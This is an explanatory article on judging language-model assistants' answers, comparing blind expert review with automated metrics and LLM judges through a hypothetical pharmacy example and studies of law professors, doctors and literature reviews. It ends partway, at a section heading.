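# Blind expert review and automated metrics for judging the answers of language-model assistants

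## What are the ways to judge an assistant's answer?

An assistant is a language model, along with any search or other tools attached to it, that answers users' questions in prose. The two main ways to judge its answers are blind expert review and automated metrics. In blind expert review, people with training or working experience in the subject read the answers without knowing which system or person wrote them. With an automated metric, a program scores the answers without a person reading them. That program is now often another large language model (LLM), called an LLM judge. Automated metrics exist mostly because expert time is scarce and expensive.

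In practice, teams combine expert review with automated metrics. Szymanski, Anuyah and colleagues (2026), in *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation*, followed a university team for twelve weeks as it built a chatbot that advises lecturers on teaching. The team used input from experts, its developers' judgment and scores from an LLM judge. The experts complained that the repetitive parts of the work tired them.

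A hypothetical pharmacy answers written questions about doses, drug interactions, how to store medicines, and whether they are safe in pregnancy. The manager wants to know whether an assistant could draft the replies. She takes 100 queries from the service's records, puts each to the assistant, and asks pharmacists to mark every answer acceptable or not acceptable. Researchers have run similar studies. *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, for instance, compared physicians' answers to real queries about drug therapy with those of ChatGPT 3.5. ChatGPT received each query in its original German, including unexplained abbreviations.

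### Why prose is harder to score than a letter

A program can grade a multiple-choice question because only one letter is right. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) formally defines grading without options as deciding whether a response belongs to the set of correct answers. If the set has one member, comparing two strings of text is enough, but most questions in ordinary language have too many correct paraphrases to list. The pharmacy's queries are harder still to grade, because an answer can start correctly and then say something dangerous, or be right for most patients but wrong for the one who asked.

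Multiple-choice tests avoid the problem of grading many acceptable answers by allowing only one, but the model then has to pick the right answer from a list, which is easier than producing it. Chandak and colleagues trained a small model on the answer options without the questions. It scored 41% on MMLU-Pro, a broad knowledge test with ten options per question, where random guessing would score 10%.

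Multiple-choice answers can overstate or understate what a model understands. On 200 items from *OVO-S-Bench* (2026), a test of how models understand space in video, one model scored 55.5% with options and 45.0% without them, counting only answers that earned full credit. Yet on the items it got wrong with options, 37% of its free answers were at least partly correct. Similarly, in *LongAudioSpan* (2026), which tests the understanding of long recordings, open-ended answers averaged only 53.8 out of 100 on items that models had got right in multiple choice, but still averaged 34.1 on items they had got wrong.

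*PRISMM-Bench* (2025) keeps the multiple-choice format because its scoring is identical on every run, whereas some LLM judges score the same answer differently when asked twice. That is a good reason for a benchmark designer to use multiple choice, but it doesn't help the pharmacy much, since patients' questions don't come with answer options.

### Scores that a program computes

**Exact match** gives credit only if the output equals a stored answer. Most benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, use it. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks from leading conferences up to 2024 and found exact match in 81.3%, LLM judges in 17.1% and human ratings in 13.0% (some use several). One of its examples is GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems with short answers. If the pharmacy stored "4 g" as the maximum daily dose of a drug,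 the answer "4 g" would score 1 and "4,000 mg" would score 0, unless the program could convert units.

**Overlap metrics** compare the answer with a human-written reference answer. BLEU and ROUGE count shared words and phrases, while BERTScore compares meaning using a language model's numerical representation of the words. Suppose the reference is "Do not take ibuprofen with warfarin", warfarin being a drug that slows blood clotting. All five words of the answer "Do take ibuprofen with warfarin" appear in the reference, but following it could put someone in hospital. "Avoid that painkiller; it raises the risk of bleeding" is acceptable even though it shares no words with the reference. *MinosEval* (2025) describes these metrics as acceptable for tasks with clear answers but poorly suited to open-ended questions, where good responses vary in style and content.

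A metric's score also depends on the reference answer. In *The Challenges of Evaluating LLM Applications* (2024), Abeysinghe and Circi used BLEURT, another metric of similarity in meaning, to score a chatbot for education reports. On questions that asked the chatbot to apply what the reports contained, the same answers scored 0.44 against an expert's reference answers and 0.24 against a novice's.

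**Rubric grading by an LLM judge** replaces the reference with a list of criteria. For the query "I take warfarin, can I have ibuprofen for my back?", a pharmacist might award four points for a warning about bleeding, three for advising against the combination unless a doctor approves it, two for naming paracetamol as the usual alternative, and one for plain language. The judge model decides which criteria the answer meets and adds up the points. The score doesn't reflect errors that the criteria don't cover, so an answer that met all four but gave a wrong dose of paracetamol would still get all ten points.

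Some LLM judges also receive a reference answer, and Chandak and colleagues treat judging with a reference as a different problem from judging without one. A judge with a reference has to determine whether two texts mean the same thing, while judging a pharmacology answer without one requires knowledge of pharmacology. How well either kind of judge agrees with experts depends heavily on the task.

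**Pairwise comparison by an LLM judge** doesn't use points. The judge compares two answers to the same query and picks the better one. If both answers warn about bleeding but only answer B also suggests paracetamol, B should win. But B would also win if A were dangerous and B slightly less so, unless the instructions let the judge reject both. Another drawback is that the number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of answers. Comparing every pair among ten assistants takes 45 judgments per query, or 4,500 for the pharmacy's 100 queries.

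### Judgments that people make

People can use the same formats, and the most common in medical studies is the **rating scale**. In *Do large language models differ in their pharmacology-related response quality*, Isleyen and Aydemir (2026) had two oral surgeons, one a specialist and one still in training, rate 108 answers from three assistants on five-point scales without knowing which assistant had written which. *Human vs. artificial intelligence* also used five points, from "very poor" to "very good", but its single score for quality combined scientific validity, currency and comprehensiveness, so a 3 could mean an outdated answer or an incomplete one.

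Rating scales also carry over poorly from one study to another. Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025), in *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, traced the later use of a well-known set of human ratings of summaries. The original annotators had rated fluency from 1 to 5, using a written definition. Later researchers asked LLM judges to rate "fluency" from 1 to 3 or from 1 to 100, sometimes with a different definition or none, and still compared the results with the original ratings.

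**Pairwise comparison** is quicker and easier for reviewers, but it provides less information. Abeysinghe and Circi's raters preferred the chatbot's answers 47% of the time on average, and the developers could not tell from this figure what to fix. They found separate ratings for qualities such as correctness, relevance and clarity more useful.

**Marking of errors** is even more useful if the aim is to fix them. The reviewer underlines the faulty passage and labels the error, for example as a wrong dose, a missed interaction or a missing warning. The prescription-checking questions in *Comparative Analysis of Generative Artificial Intelligence Systems in Solving Clinical Pharmacy Problems* could supply the labels, since they cover unsuitable drug choice, dosage, combination, route and duration. **Written reasons** are the slowest form of review, but they record details that a five-point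 scale can't, and a colleague can check them. For example, a pharmacist might write, "correct for a healthy adult, but this patient mentioned kidney disease."

### Experts and the voting public

Most human judgments of assistants come from visitors to the website Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena, then LMArena) rather than from experts. By the site's own description, anyone can compare anonymous models side by side and vote. Constantin (2026) writes in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* that every major lab uses its rankings. A visitor types a prompt, reads two answers, and then picks a winner, calls a tie or chooses "both are bad". The site shows which models wrote the answers only after the visitor votes.

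Arena's votes are blind and cast by humans, but they aren't expert review, because voters choose their own questions and nobody checks whether they know the answers. A person who asks about warfarin can judge whether a reply is clear and sounds confident, but may be unable to judge whether it is true. Still, the founding paper on Arena found that its votes agreed with expert judgment, as *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026) notes. What counts as an expert also varies. *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation* (2026) compares 57,477 Arena votes with 3,355 judgments from 58 "expert-level" annotators and finds the smaller set much more robust, but most of those annotators were graduate students. That may be adequate for general chat, but a pharmacy assessing answers about drug interactions would want to know what the students were studying.

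People can become stricter judges over time, which matters for every kind of human judgment. In *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) studied about 1.26 million public Arena votes from 2023 and 2024 on pairs of models that had not changed. In the fourteen pairs that were compared often in both years, the share of "both are bad" votes rose from 15.5% to 23.3%. Over 2024, the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner stayed flat. Voters kept the same order of preference but raised their standards. A pharmacy that repeats its review a year later should therefore check whether its pharmacists have changed their standard for an "acceptable" answer.

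### Validity and reliability

In measurement theory, a measure has **validity** if it measures the right thing and **reliability** if it gives the same result when repeated. Chehbouni and colleagues write that systematic error, or bias, reduces validity, while random error reduces reliability. A program that graded a pharmacy assistant's answers by their length would be perfectly reliable but useless as a measure of safety.

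LLM judges can have a less obvious form of the same problem. They can pass a test of consistency but still keep their verdict when it should change. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked seven LLM judges whether scientific claims went beyond their evidence. The judges kept their verdict 94.5% of the time when an edit left the substance alone, but changed it only 31.9% of the time when an edit changed the correct verdict.

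Much of the dispute between expert review and automated scoring is about whether a study lacks reliability or validity. Critics of automated metrics mostly argue that the scores are repeatable but measure the wrong thing, while critics of expert review mostly argue that experts look for the right thing but disagree with each other. Neither criticism holds automatically, so one has to look at the particular study. Some LLM judges are also unreliable, as the repeat scoring in *PRISMM-Bench* showed. Chehbouni and colleagues doubt the validity of many human ratings because the people who collected them defined their criteria loosely or not at all.

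### Two pharmacists and one hundred answers

**Inter-rater agreement** is the usual check on the reliability of human reviewers. It measures how often, or how closely, two people reach the same verdict when they judge the same answers separately, such as two pharmacists who each mark all 100 answers.

| | Second accepts | Second rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First accepts** | 70 | 12 | 82 |
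| **First rejects** | 8 | 10 | 18 |
| **Total** | 78 | 22 | 100 |

They agree on 80 answers, so observed agreement is 0.80. But two people who both accept most answers will often agree by luck. Cohen's **kappa** corrects for that. If the first pharmacist accepted 82% of answers at random and the second 78%, both would accept the same answer with probability 0.82 × 0.78, or about 0.64. Both would reject it with probability 0.18 × 0.22, or about 0.04. Chance agreement is therefore about 0.68. Kappa is the agreement achieved beyond chance, divided by the most that was available beyond chance:

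kappa = (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) ≈ 0.38

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Kappa is only 0.38 here, despite raw agreement of 0.80, because both pharmacists accepted most of the answers. If each had accepted exactly half, chance agreement would be 0.50, and the same 80 agreements would give a kappa of 0.60. But the low kappa also reflects a real difference: the pharmacists agree far less about bad answers, which are the ones the manager is worried about, than about good ones. Of the 30 answers that at least one pharmacist rejected, both rejected only 10.

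The gap between percentage agreement and kappa can be wider in real studies. In *High Agreement and High Prevalence* (Zec, Soriani and colleagues, 2017), three evaluators classified 57 clinical trials. Agreement was 84% on whether a trial had randomised individuals or communities, but kappa was 0.04 because nearly every trial had randomised individuals. The verdicts split more evenly on whether the trials were of good quality, and there agreement was 87% and kappa 0.74.

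Statisticians disagree about how to handle this. *Interrater Reliability Estimation via Maximum Likelihood for Gwet's Chance Agreement Model* objects that kappa treats raters as if they were guessing. Two pharmacists may accept most answers because most answers are good, but kappa treats the resulting agreement as expected by chance. Zec and colleagues recommend another coefficient, AC1, which estimates chance agreement differently. For the two pharmacists, AC1 is about 0.71, while kappa is 0.38. On a popular scale that Landis and Koch proposed in 1977, without evidence for its cut-offs, the same ratings therefore show "substantial" agreement by AC1 and only "fair" agreement by kappa. *Multi-Label Agreement* (2026) relays the warning that AC1 cannot simply replace kappa, because it uses a different model of chance. It is sensible to report raw agreement next to any corrected figure, as *LLM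 Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) does for data in which one label dominates.

The pharmacists then discuss the 20 answers they disagreed on. They accept 8, reject 12 and keep their 80 shared verdicts, which brings the total accepted to 78 of the 100. The second pharmacist had also accepted 78 on her own, but this is a coincidence, because the 8 answers accepted after discussion need not be the 8 that only she had accepted. Kappa stays at 0.38 because it is calculated from the verdicts they first reached separately.

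## How is a blind expert review carried out?

The first step in a blind expert review is to choose the claim it has to support, because the claim determines which queries, answers and reviewers the study needs. To claim that her pharmacists would send nine out of ten of the assistant's drafts unchanged, the pharmacy manager needs only the assistant's answers and a verdict on each. If she wants to claim that the drafts are as good as the pharmacists' own, she also needs answers that pharmacists wrote under their usual time pressure. If she collects verdicts before choosing the claim, she may learn which of two answers her pharmacists prefer but not whether either was safe to send.

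### Drawing the queries and generating the answers

The manager then draws the queries, ideally at random from the service's records. If she picks the ones she remembers, she will pick too many unusual ones. Queries invented by colleagues probably won't have the spelling mistakes and omissions that make real ones hard. In a comparison of medical AI tools reported by TechTarget, researchers at NYU Langone Health and the University of Texas at Austin took 100 of the queries physicians had put to language models, and twelve clinicians reviewed the answers blind. A drawback of purely random sampling is that only two or three of the pharmacy's 100 queries may concern pregnancy. The manager can instead draw a fixed number of each type, as long as she weights the results to match the usual mix before quoting an overall rate.

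She enters each query into the assistant and records the model's version, the date, the full prompt, any search tools and any setting that controls how much answers vary between runs. Companies update their products, so without these records nobody can tell later which version the pharmacists judged. She also has to keep the first answer. If she reruns a query whenever the answer looks poor, the study measures the assistant combined with her screening of its answers. Researchers who want to know how much answers vary can run every query several times, as *Evaluation of the accuracy of large language models* did with questions about bone cancer.

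### Hiding the source and randomising the order

A blind review hides the source of each answer because source labels affect reviewers' judgments. In *It Cannot Be Right If It Was Written by AI* (2024), lawyers and law students read legal documents labeled as written by either a person or an AI, and they consistently rated those labeled as human-written more correct. The bone cancer study replaced model names and test-run numbers with random codes, and its two clinicians saw only the question and the answer.

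Formatting can also reveal the source, so the manager should give all the answers the same typeface and layout. She should delete pharmacists' signatures and openings such as "As an AI language model", but she should keep a recommendation to see a doctor even if it sounds like a chatbot, because deleting it would change the medical advice. Reviewers may still guess who wrote what, even after careful editing.

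If reviewers see two answers side by side, the answers should be in random order. *Can the current trends of AI handle a full course of mathematics?* (2025) compared human and AI answers to 16 questions from students, and respondents favoured the human answer on 12 of them. But the human answer was always labelled A. Any habit of choosing the first option would have favoured the human answers, and a respondent who recognised one AI answer could have identified the other 15.

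### Choosing reviewers and training them on the form

One reviewer per answer is rarely enough. In *CDTD-Agent*, thirty senior clinicians rated recommendations for a single diabetes case on eight criteria. The study measured their agreement with the intraclass correlation, which estimates the share of the variation in scores, from 0 to 1, that comes from real differences between the answers. For a single reviewer, the correlation ranged from 0.045 to 0.771 across the criteria. By a standard formula, averaging the scores of three such reviewers would raise the highest correlation to about 0.91 but the lowest to only about 0.12.

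The manager also has to divide each assistant's answers evenly among the reviewers. If a strict pharmacist reviews most of assistant X's answers and a lenient one reviews most of Y's, Y will look better even if the two assistants are equally good. She should also record who the reviewers are. *The Aloe Family recipe for open and specialized healthcare LLMs* recruited reviewers from a mailing list of 13,000 registered physicians in Spain and asked for at least five years of practice. To protect privacy, it didn't store the reviewers' experience or speciality, so readers can't check how experienced they were.

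Reviewers then need training on the form, because two pharmacists may agree that an answer omits a minor side effect and still disagree about whether that makes it "not acceptable". Written definitions and a practice round on answers outside the sample help. It also helps to ask reviewers only what they can judge. In *A No-Code, Guideline-Based Custom GPT Outperforms Cardiologists in Response Quality*, which tested answers about a rare heart disease, cardiologists rated five qualities, including accuracy and completeness, while nonspecialists rated only how well an answer addressed the question and how useful it was. Both groups received a description of each point on the scale.

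### From verdicts to a result

Reviewers should give their verdicts separately. If the pharmacists talk while they work, the junior one may adopt the senior one's opinion, and they will seem to agree more than they would have independently. Reviewers should also write down their reasons, at least for rejections. Otherwise the manager may know that 22 answers failed but not whether the cause was wrong doses or bad grammar.

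When reviewers disagree, they can discuss the answer, a third expert can decide, or the manager can report the split unresolved. Leaving it unresolved makes sense for a question of taste. But if one pharmacist has noticed a dangerous interaction that the other missed, a majority vote or an average could hide the most important finding in the study. In every case, the manager should keep the original verdicts for calculating kappa.

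The last step is the analysis, which she should plan before she links the codes to the names. If she waits, she could be tempted to count "acceptable after a small edit" as a pass for the assistant she hopes to buy. Analysts can also credit results to the wrong model if they mix up the aliases, as Kocaman, Kaya and colleagues (2025) warn in *Clinical Large Language Model Evaluation by Expert Review (CLEVER)*.

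### Law professors judge their colleagues and two AI systems

Salinas, Frieders and colleagues followed most of this procedure in *Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers* (2026). They wanted to know whether AI can answer students' short questions about contract law to the standard that law professors apply to one another. They invited all sixty professors who had taught in the previous four years from the same casebook, a textbook built around court decisions. Sixteen professors from 14 US law schools took part.

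Each professor submitted eight questions like those students ask after class, and the researchers chose 40. Ten were about a particular case or statute, ten about legal doctrine, ten about policy, and ten about hypothetical situations. In one hypothetical, someone promises $10,000 to the winner of a swimming race to Alcatraz, then shouts "I revoke!" when the swimmers are halfway there. Each professor then answered ten questions that colleagues had written. The researchers asked them to spend no more than three minutes on each and to avoid research.

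The AI answers came from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and from NotebookLM, a Google tool that runs largely on the same model but could consult the casebook. The researchers based the length limits on the sample answers that professors had submitted with their questions. They asked the models for 50 to 108 words, the range of the middle half of the samples, and ideally about 90, the average. They allowed up to 155, the length of the longest sample, if the question needed it. To match structure, they banned bullet points, filler and restating the question, and told the models to sound as if they hadn't done any research.

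The researchers then standardised the typography. They kept praise such as "great question", because many of the professors had written it too. Julian Nyarko, who led the study, says in Stanford Law School's *When AI Outperforms Law Professors* that they also deleted openings in which a model called itself an LLM.

The professors judged the answers on a website that showed two at a time, in random positions, and never showed professors their own answers. They had to pick the one they would rather give to a student, and ties were not allowed. They could also flag either answer as harmful to learning and leave a comment. They made 2,918 comparisons, covering only 40 questions. Some comparisons were between the two AI systems, so the headline win rate is based on the rest.

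Gemini won 75.9% of its comparisons with professors, and NotebookLM won 74.8%. All sixteen judges chose the AI answers more often than their colleagues' answers, with the lowest rate for any judge at 56%. The professors differed much more as writers than as judges, winning between 3% and 51% of their comparisons with the AI systems.

On average, judges flagged 3.5% of the AI answers and 12.1% of the professors' answers as harmful to learning. Individual professors' rates ranged from 1% to almost 40%, and the lowest was below either AI system's rate.

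### How much of the preference was style?

The professors may have favoured answers that were smoothly written. To test this, Salinas and colleagues measured seven features of each answer: length, organisation, nuance, legal references, confidence of tone, readability, and teaching devices such as guiding questions. They then estimated how well differences in these features predicted which answer the professors preferred.

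Length mattered most, even though the prompts limited it. An answer one standard deviation longer (on a logarithmic scale) than an otherwise similar answer would be expected to win about 65% of the time. Answers that were easier to read or had more teaching devices won less often.

But the AI answers won more often than the seven features together predicted. The gap was especially large among the answers predicted to be least likely to win. The paper concludes that style explains only part of the preference, but it doesn't give a percentage.

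This is a reasonable reply to the claim that the professors simply liked longer answers. It is a weaker reply to the broader objection, because seven measures computed from words and sentence structure can't capture everything about how a text reads. Length is also partly a matter of substance, since an answer that covers more exceptions is longer and may also be better. Nyarko's impression was that the AI answers were more complete and covered exceptions, while the professors tended to go straight to the point.

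The professors' three-minute limit could explain some of the difference in completeness. Nyarko defends the limit by saying that professors also have little time when a student comes to their door. The researchers also checked whether unfamiliar topics had made the professors' answers worse. The professors had marked 14 of their 153 answers as outside their course or as needing research, and leaving these out barely changed the results. So the study is a fair test of AI against quick answers from professors, but it doesn't show what the same professors would write in half an hour.

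### How far did the professors agree?

Salinas and colleagues take agreement between judges as evidence that the professors applied a shared professional standard, not just private tastes. For pairs of one Gemini answer and one professor's answer, they calculated how often two judges chose the same answer. The average was 0.77 for policy questions, 0.68 for questions about cases and statutes, and about 0.65 for doctrine and hypotheticals.

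The researchers compared the agreement figures with a minimum, |1 − 2p|, where p is the share of judges who chose the AI's answer. Agreement was well above the minimum on most questions, so they concluded that the judges shared more than a preference for the AI's answers.

Agreement can exceed this minimum even when judges choose at random. Suppose four judges toss coins and split two against two. Two of the six pairs of judges agree, so agreement is 0.33, while the minimum is 0 because p is 0.5. Under the paper's test, this result would count as evidence of a shared professional standard.

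Chance agreement, which kappa also uses, is a better baseline. If every judge chose Gemini at random 76% of the time, the probability that two judges would agree is 0.76² + 0.24², or about 0.63. The professors agreed clearly more often than that on policy questions but only slightly more often on the other three kinds.

The study has better evidence for a shared standard. Judges were more likely to pick a colleague's answer over the AI's if the other judges had rated that colleague highly. Random choices would also be very unlikely to produce one professor who wins 3% of the time and another who wins 51%. The professors probably did share some idea of a good answer, but they often disagreed about which of two answers was better.

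The judges also appear to be among the paper's authors. The author list has exactly sixteen people from outside Stanford, who work at 14 institutions. They therefore knew what the study was testing. But they could have favoured either result only if they recognised the AI's answers. Nyarko says none of them reported being able to, but he doesn't rule it out.

### A preference, and not a test of accuracy or learning

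The result shows which of two short answers a professor would rather give to a student. The researchers asked judges to consider doctrinal accuracy, clarity and usefulness for teaching, but to go with their overall judgment, and nobody scored accuracy separately. In the researchers' trial runs, a comparison took 45 seconds on average, about as long as it takes to read two 90-word answers. A judge working at that speed would notice a glaring mistake but wouldn't have time to look up a case, so an answer with a subtle legal error could win.

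The researchers say they chose to measure preference because quality in law often depends on judgment. Sarath Sanga, a co-author at Yale, says in Stanford University's *AI outperforms law professors in blind study* (2026), "Two opposing arguments can both be good." That is a good argument for using preference on the ten questions that their writers labelled as having no clear answer. But the writers labelled 24 of the 40 questions as having one clear answer, or a narrow set of compatible ones. For those, the researchers could also have asked the professors to mark each answer right or wrong.

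The paper concedes that its results don't prove better learning outcomes for students, and it recommends randomised trials in real courses. Nyarko mentions another study in which students who had used AI on one problem gave up sooner on the next, when they had to work without it. He would offer students AI for short questions but not for homework.

He is also "cautiously optimistic" that the result extends to other areas of law, since the AI's advantage was similar for all four kinds of question, but he acknowledges that AI performed less well in a colleague's study of intellectual property law. The sample also limits the study, because professors from the 14 top-ranked law schools made up 38% of the participants but only 22% of those invited. In their May 2026 working paper, Salinas and colleagues say they can't tell whether other law teachers share the same standard.

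### CLEVER, a protocol for doctors

CLEVER uses the same method in medicine, but with a different form and far fewer reviewers. Kocaman and colleagues compared GPT-4o, a general model from OpenAI, with two medical models from John Snow Labs. Doctors wrote 500 test cases from scratch so that no model could have seen them in training. The cases fell into four roughly equal groups: summarising clinical texts, extracting facts from patients' notes, answering questions about biomedical research, and answering open medical questions.

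The three reviewers in CLEVER were doctors, one a professor with 25 years of clinical experience and the other two with one year and three years. They saw the answers in shuffled order without the models' names. For factual accuracy, clinical relevance and conciseness, they could choose either answer, call the two equal, or reject both. The law professors had to pick a winner even when both answers were poor, and could only add a flag. CLEVER's form would be the safer choice for the pharmacy.

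The smaller medical model did best on summaries. The doctors preferred its accuracy in 47% of cases and GPT-4o's in 25%, and called the two equal in 22%. On extracting facts, it led on accuracy by 35% to 24%. On open medical questions, it led on accuracy by only five percentage points and didn't beat GPT-4o on relevance.

According to the paper's abstract, doctors preferred the smaller medical model "45% to 92% more often". The upper figure matches the result for relevance in summaries, where the doctors chose the medical model in 48% of cases and GPT-4o in 25%. The figure is correct, since 48 is 92% more than 25, but a hurried reader could think the model won 92% of the time rather than 48%.

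The doctors agreed with each other even less than the law professors did. On factual accuracy, the intraclass correlation for a single reviewer was between −0.10 and 0.14, depending on the formula. They agreed better on conciseness. The paper reports that 100 cases went into the agreement analysis, but the statistics in its table fit a sample of 50. Intraclass correlation is also a doubtful choice, because it is meant for numerical scores and CLEVER's four options are categories.

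When the same doctors repeated their reviews two weeks later, about 83% of their verdicts were unchanged. Each doctor was fairly consistent, but the three applied different standards. The correlation was lowest under the formula that counts a reviewer's general leaning as disagreement, which suggests that some doctors favoured certain options throughout. Three other doctors might have produced quite different percentages. The paper describes how doctors reached consensus on the test cases, but it describes no similar step for the verdicts.

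Kocaman and colleagues declare no conflicts of interest in their published paper, although three of the four work for John Snow Labs, which sells language models for health care. They describe the reviewers as employees of the company in one place and as external contractors in another. They recommend fully independent reviewers for future studies.

A doctor who doesn't know which answer came from the company's model can't easily favour it. But blinding doesn't affect decisions made before the review, such as which tasks to include and which qualities to rate. CLEVER, for example, gave conciseness the same weight as factual accuracy, and acknowledges that the company's models may have done well on conciseness because the company had trained them to be brief.

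## How well do automated metrics match expert judgment?

Automated scoring allows studies that would be far too slow and expensive for a panel of experts. In *PRBench*, Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues (2025) tested 20 models on 1,100 questions about law and finance. They ran every test three times, and an LLM judge scored the answers against 19,356 criteria written by professionals, giving more than a million verdicts. By contrast, in *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), experts comparing pieces of professional work took more than an hour per comparison on average.

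Automated scoring is also easier to repeat. An overlap metric always gives the same answer the same score, although an LLM judge may not. When the assistant's developer releases a new version, the pharmacy manager can score 10,000 new answers overnight, whereas her pharmacists would have to start reading again.

Automated scoring is enough for some queries. If a patient asks for the maximum daily dose of paracetamol, a program can find the number in the answer, convert the units and compare it with the official figure. It can also check that an answer stays under 150 words or links to a page that exists. A pharmacist would get the same results more slowly. But these checks cover only what someone thought to check, so an answer that passes because it gives the correct maximum dose could still harm a patient who mentioned liver disease.

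### Counting shared words

As the warfarin example showed, an overlap metric can give a high score to a dangerous answer and a low score to a correct paraphrase. Suppose the reference answer for a patient with arthritis is "Take methotrexate once a week, always on the same day." Taking it every day can be fatal. The answer "Take methotrexate once a day, always at the same time" shares eight of its ten words with the reference, so ROUGE-1, which counts shared single words, gives it 0.8 out of 1. The correct answer "This medicine is weekly, so pick one weekday and stick to it" shares no words with the reference and scores 0.

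BERTScore would probably handle the correct paraphrase better, but it might not penalise the dangerous answer much, because the two instructions are so similar apart from how often to take the drug.

*Beyond BLEU* (Nainia, Vignes-Lebbe and colleagues, 2025) compared overlap metrics with a biodiversity expert's ratings of 100 answers from a French-language system for questions about plant descriptions. The expert rated each answer from 1 to 5 on accuracy and four other qualities. The correlation with accuracy was 0.22 for BLEU, 0.29 for ROUGE-L (which measures matching words in the same order) and 0.32 for BERTScore. A correlation of 1 would mean the metric rose and fell exactly in line with the expert's ratings, and 0 would mean no such relationship.

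One question asked for the colour of the hairs under a plant's leaflets. The system answered that they were white and added, correctly according to the description, that they were dense and semi-erect. The expert gave the answer full marks, but it scored 1.7 out of 100 on BLEU and 22 on ROUGE-L because the reference gave only the colour. Another answer left one organ out of a list and still scored 80 on ROUGE-L. In a third case, the fault was in the reference, which described both the base and the tip of the leaves when the question asked only about the base. An answer that kept to the question scored 8 on BLEU.

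These examples show that overlap metrics can underrate good answers. The study provides less evidence that they overrate bad ones. Nainia and colleagues warn that answers with critical errors can get high scores, but the expert rated all three of their printed examples 5 for accuracy. The average accuracy rating was 4.74, and when nearly every answer gets top marks, the ratings vary little, which tends to lower their correlation with a metric. Only one expert rated the answers, so the study can't show whether a second expert would have matched the first much better than BERTScore did.

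In the second comparison, *Expert Versus Metric-Based Evaluation*, Balsamski, Kanclerz and colleagues (2025) put 113 applicants' questions about university admissions to five models, each in three configurations, and scored the answers with ROUGE, BERTScore and an LLM judge. Experts then rated each model's best-scoring configuration. Of these five, OpenAI's system ranked first on all three metrics, but the experts ranked it fourth. It had answered "I don't know" to 62 of the questions, and the experts gave 64 of its answers the lowest mark. DeepSeek's system had a ROUGE score of only 0.07, yet the experts rated it above OpenAI's.

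Balsamski and colleagues conclude, on weak evidence, that the LLM judge came closest to the experts, because its average score was the nearest to theirs for three of the five models. The experts' figures are shares of the maximum mark on a scale from 1 to 5, so they can't fall below 0.2, while a ROUGE score can be 0. Even on identical scales, two averages can match when the individual scores differ for every answer. The researchers also tested whether each metric's scores were systematically higher or lower than the experts', but this doesn't show whether the metric and the experts gave high scores to the same answers. The ranking of the models is more informative, and the LLM judge's ranking had the same error about OpenAI's system as the rankings from the two simpler metrics.

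### How LLM judges go wrong

An LLM judge can match "pick one weekday" to "once a week", and a good one should flag "once a day" as dangerous. But LLM judges have biases, which are more serious than random errors because they don't cancel out over many answers.

Models used as judges have a well-known bias towards length and detail. In *InsightPro*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) had two models rate AI-generated research ideas, first as short summaries and then as full proposals. For one of their systems, the average rating for soundness rose from 3.79 to 4.08 out of 5, while the ratings for importance fell slightly. Some of the rise may be deserved, since a full proposal explains its assumptions better. But a manager comparing a talkative assistant with a terse one could mistake this effect for a difference in knowledge. Expert review may have the same problem, since the law professors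 who compared AI answers with their colleagues' also tended to choose longer ones.

In pairwise comparisons, a judge may favour an answer because of its position. The usual precaution is to ask twice, with the order reversed, and to count a win only if the same answer is chosen both times. Test builders can also introduce a position bias by accident, by putting the better answer on one side too often. Wu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Build a Benchmark That Actually Measures Taste*, report a position skew of 0.916 in their pairs of good and bad designs before they randomised the sides. A judge that always chose the side where the good design usually appeared would have been right about 92% of the time without looking at either design.

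Judges may also favour models from their own family. The automated grader in *GDPval*, which runs on OpenAI's GPT-5, agreed less well with experts about the work of OpenAI's stronger models. However, *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (Buckley, Kanjee and colleagues, 2026) had GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro grade one another's answers to clinical questions and found no systematic preference for their own. Choosing a judge from a different company is a simple precaution, but it is still worth testing a given judge for this bias on the task at hand.

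Leniency is the most dangerous bias for the pharmacy. In *SoundnessBench* (2026), Llama 3.3 70B caught only 5.4% of the research proposals that experts had judged unsound. A harsher prompt raised this to 55.6%, but the model then rejected about a quarter of the sound proposals, all of which it had accepted before. Raw agreement can hide leniency. If pharmacists accept 80 of 100 answers, a judge that approves all 100 agrees with them 80% of the time but catches none of the 20 they rejected.

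### Experts ranked human drafts first, and a judge ranked them eighth

The bias may extend to AI writing in general. In *LitReview Arena*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked 105 people who had written papers on AI to compare drafts of literature reviews, which summarise the research on a topic. Each person received topics from their own field and saw two unlabelled drafts in random order. They chose a winner, called a tie or rejected both on each of five criteria, including structure and overall usefulness. On overall usefulness, 904 comparisons between an AI draft and a human draft had a winner, and the AI draft won 208 of them.

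The researchers then gave 500 of the comparisons to Qwen3-235B, an open model, as an LLM judge, and converted both sets of verdicts into chess-style ratings. In the experts' ratings, the human drafts came first of ten with 1,669 and GPT-5.2 came second with 1,449. In the judge's, GPT-5.2 came first with 2,490 and the human drafts came eighth with 310.

Zhao and colleagues think the judge scored fluent, model-like writing as if it were quality. This is plausible, but the ratings alone can't show which feature of the drafts was responsible. The instructions also differed. The experts had a guide with good and bad examples and a warning against overvaluing fluency, while the judge had a minimal prompt that forced it to choose. At least part of the problem was correctable, because when the researchers gave the same model examples of expert verdicts on similar drafts, the correlation between its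 ranking and the experts' rose from 0.47 to 0.79.

A second LLM judge would not have revealed the problem. On overall usefulness, Qwen3-235B agreed with DeepSeek-V3.2 in about 75% of comparisons but with the experts in only 61%. The two models appear to have shared some preferences that the experts lacked, so checking one judge against another may only confirm the mistakes they share.

### Comparing judges with a human baseline

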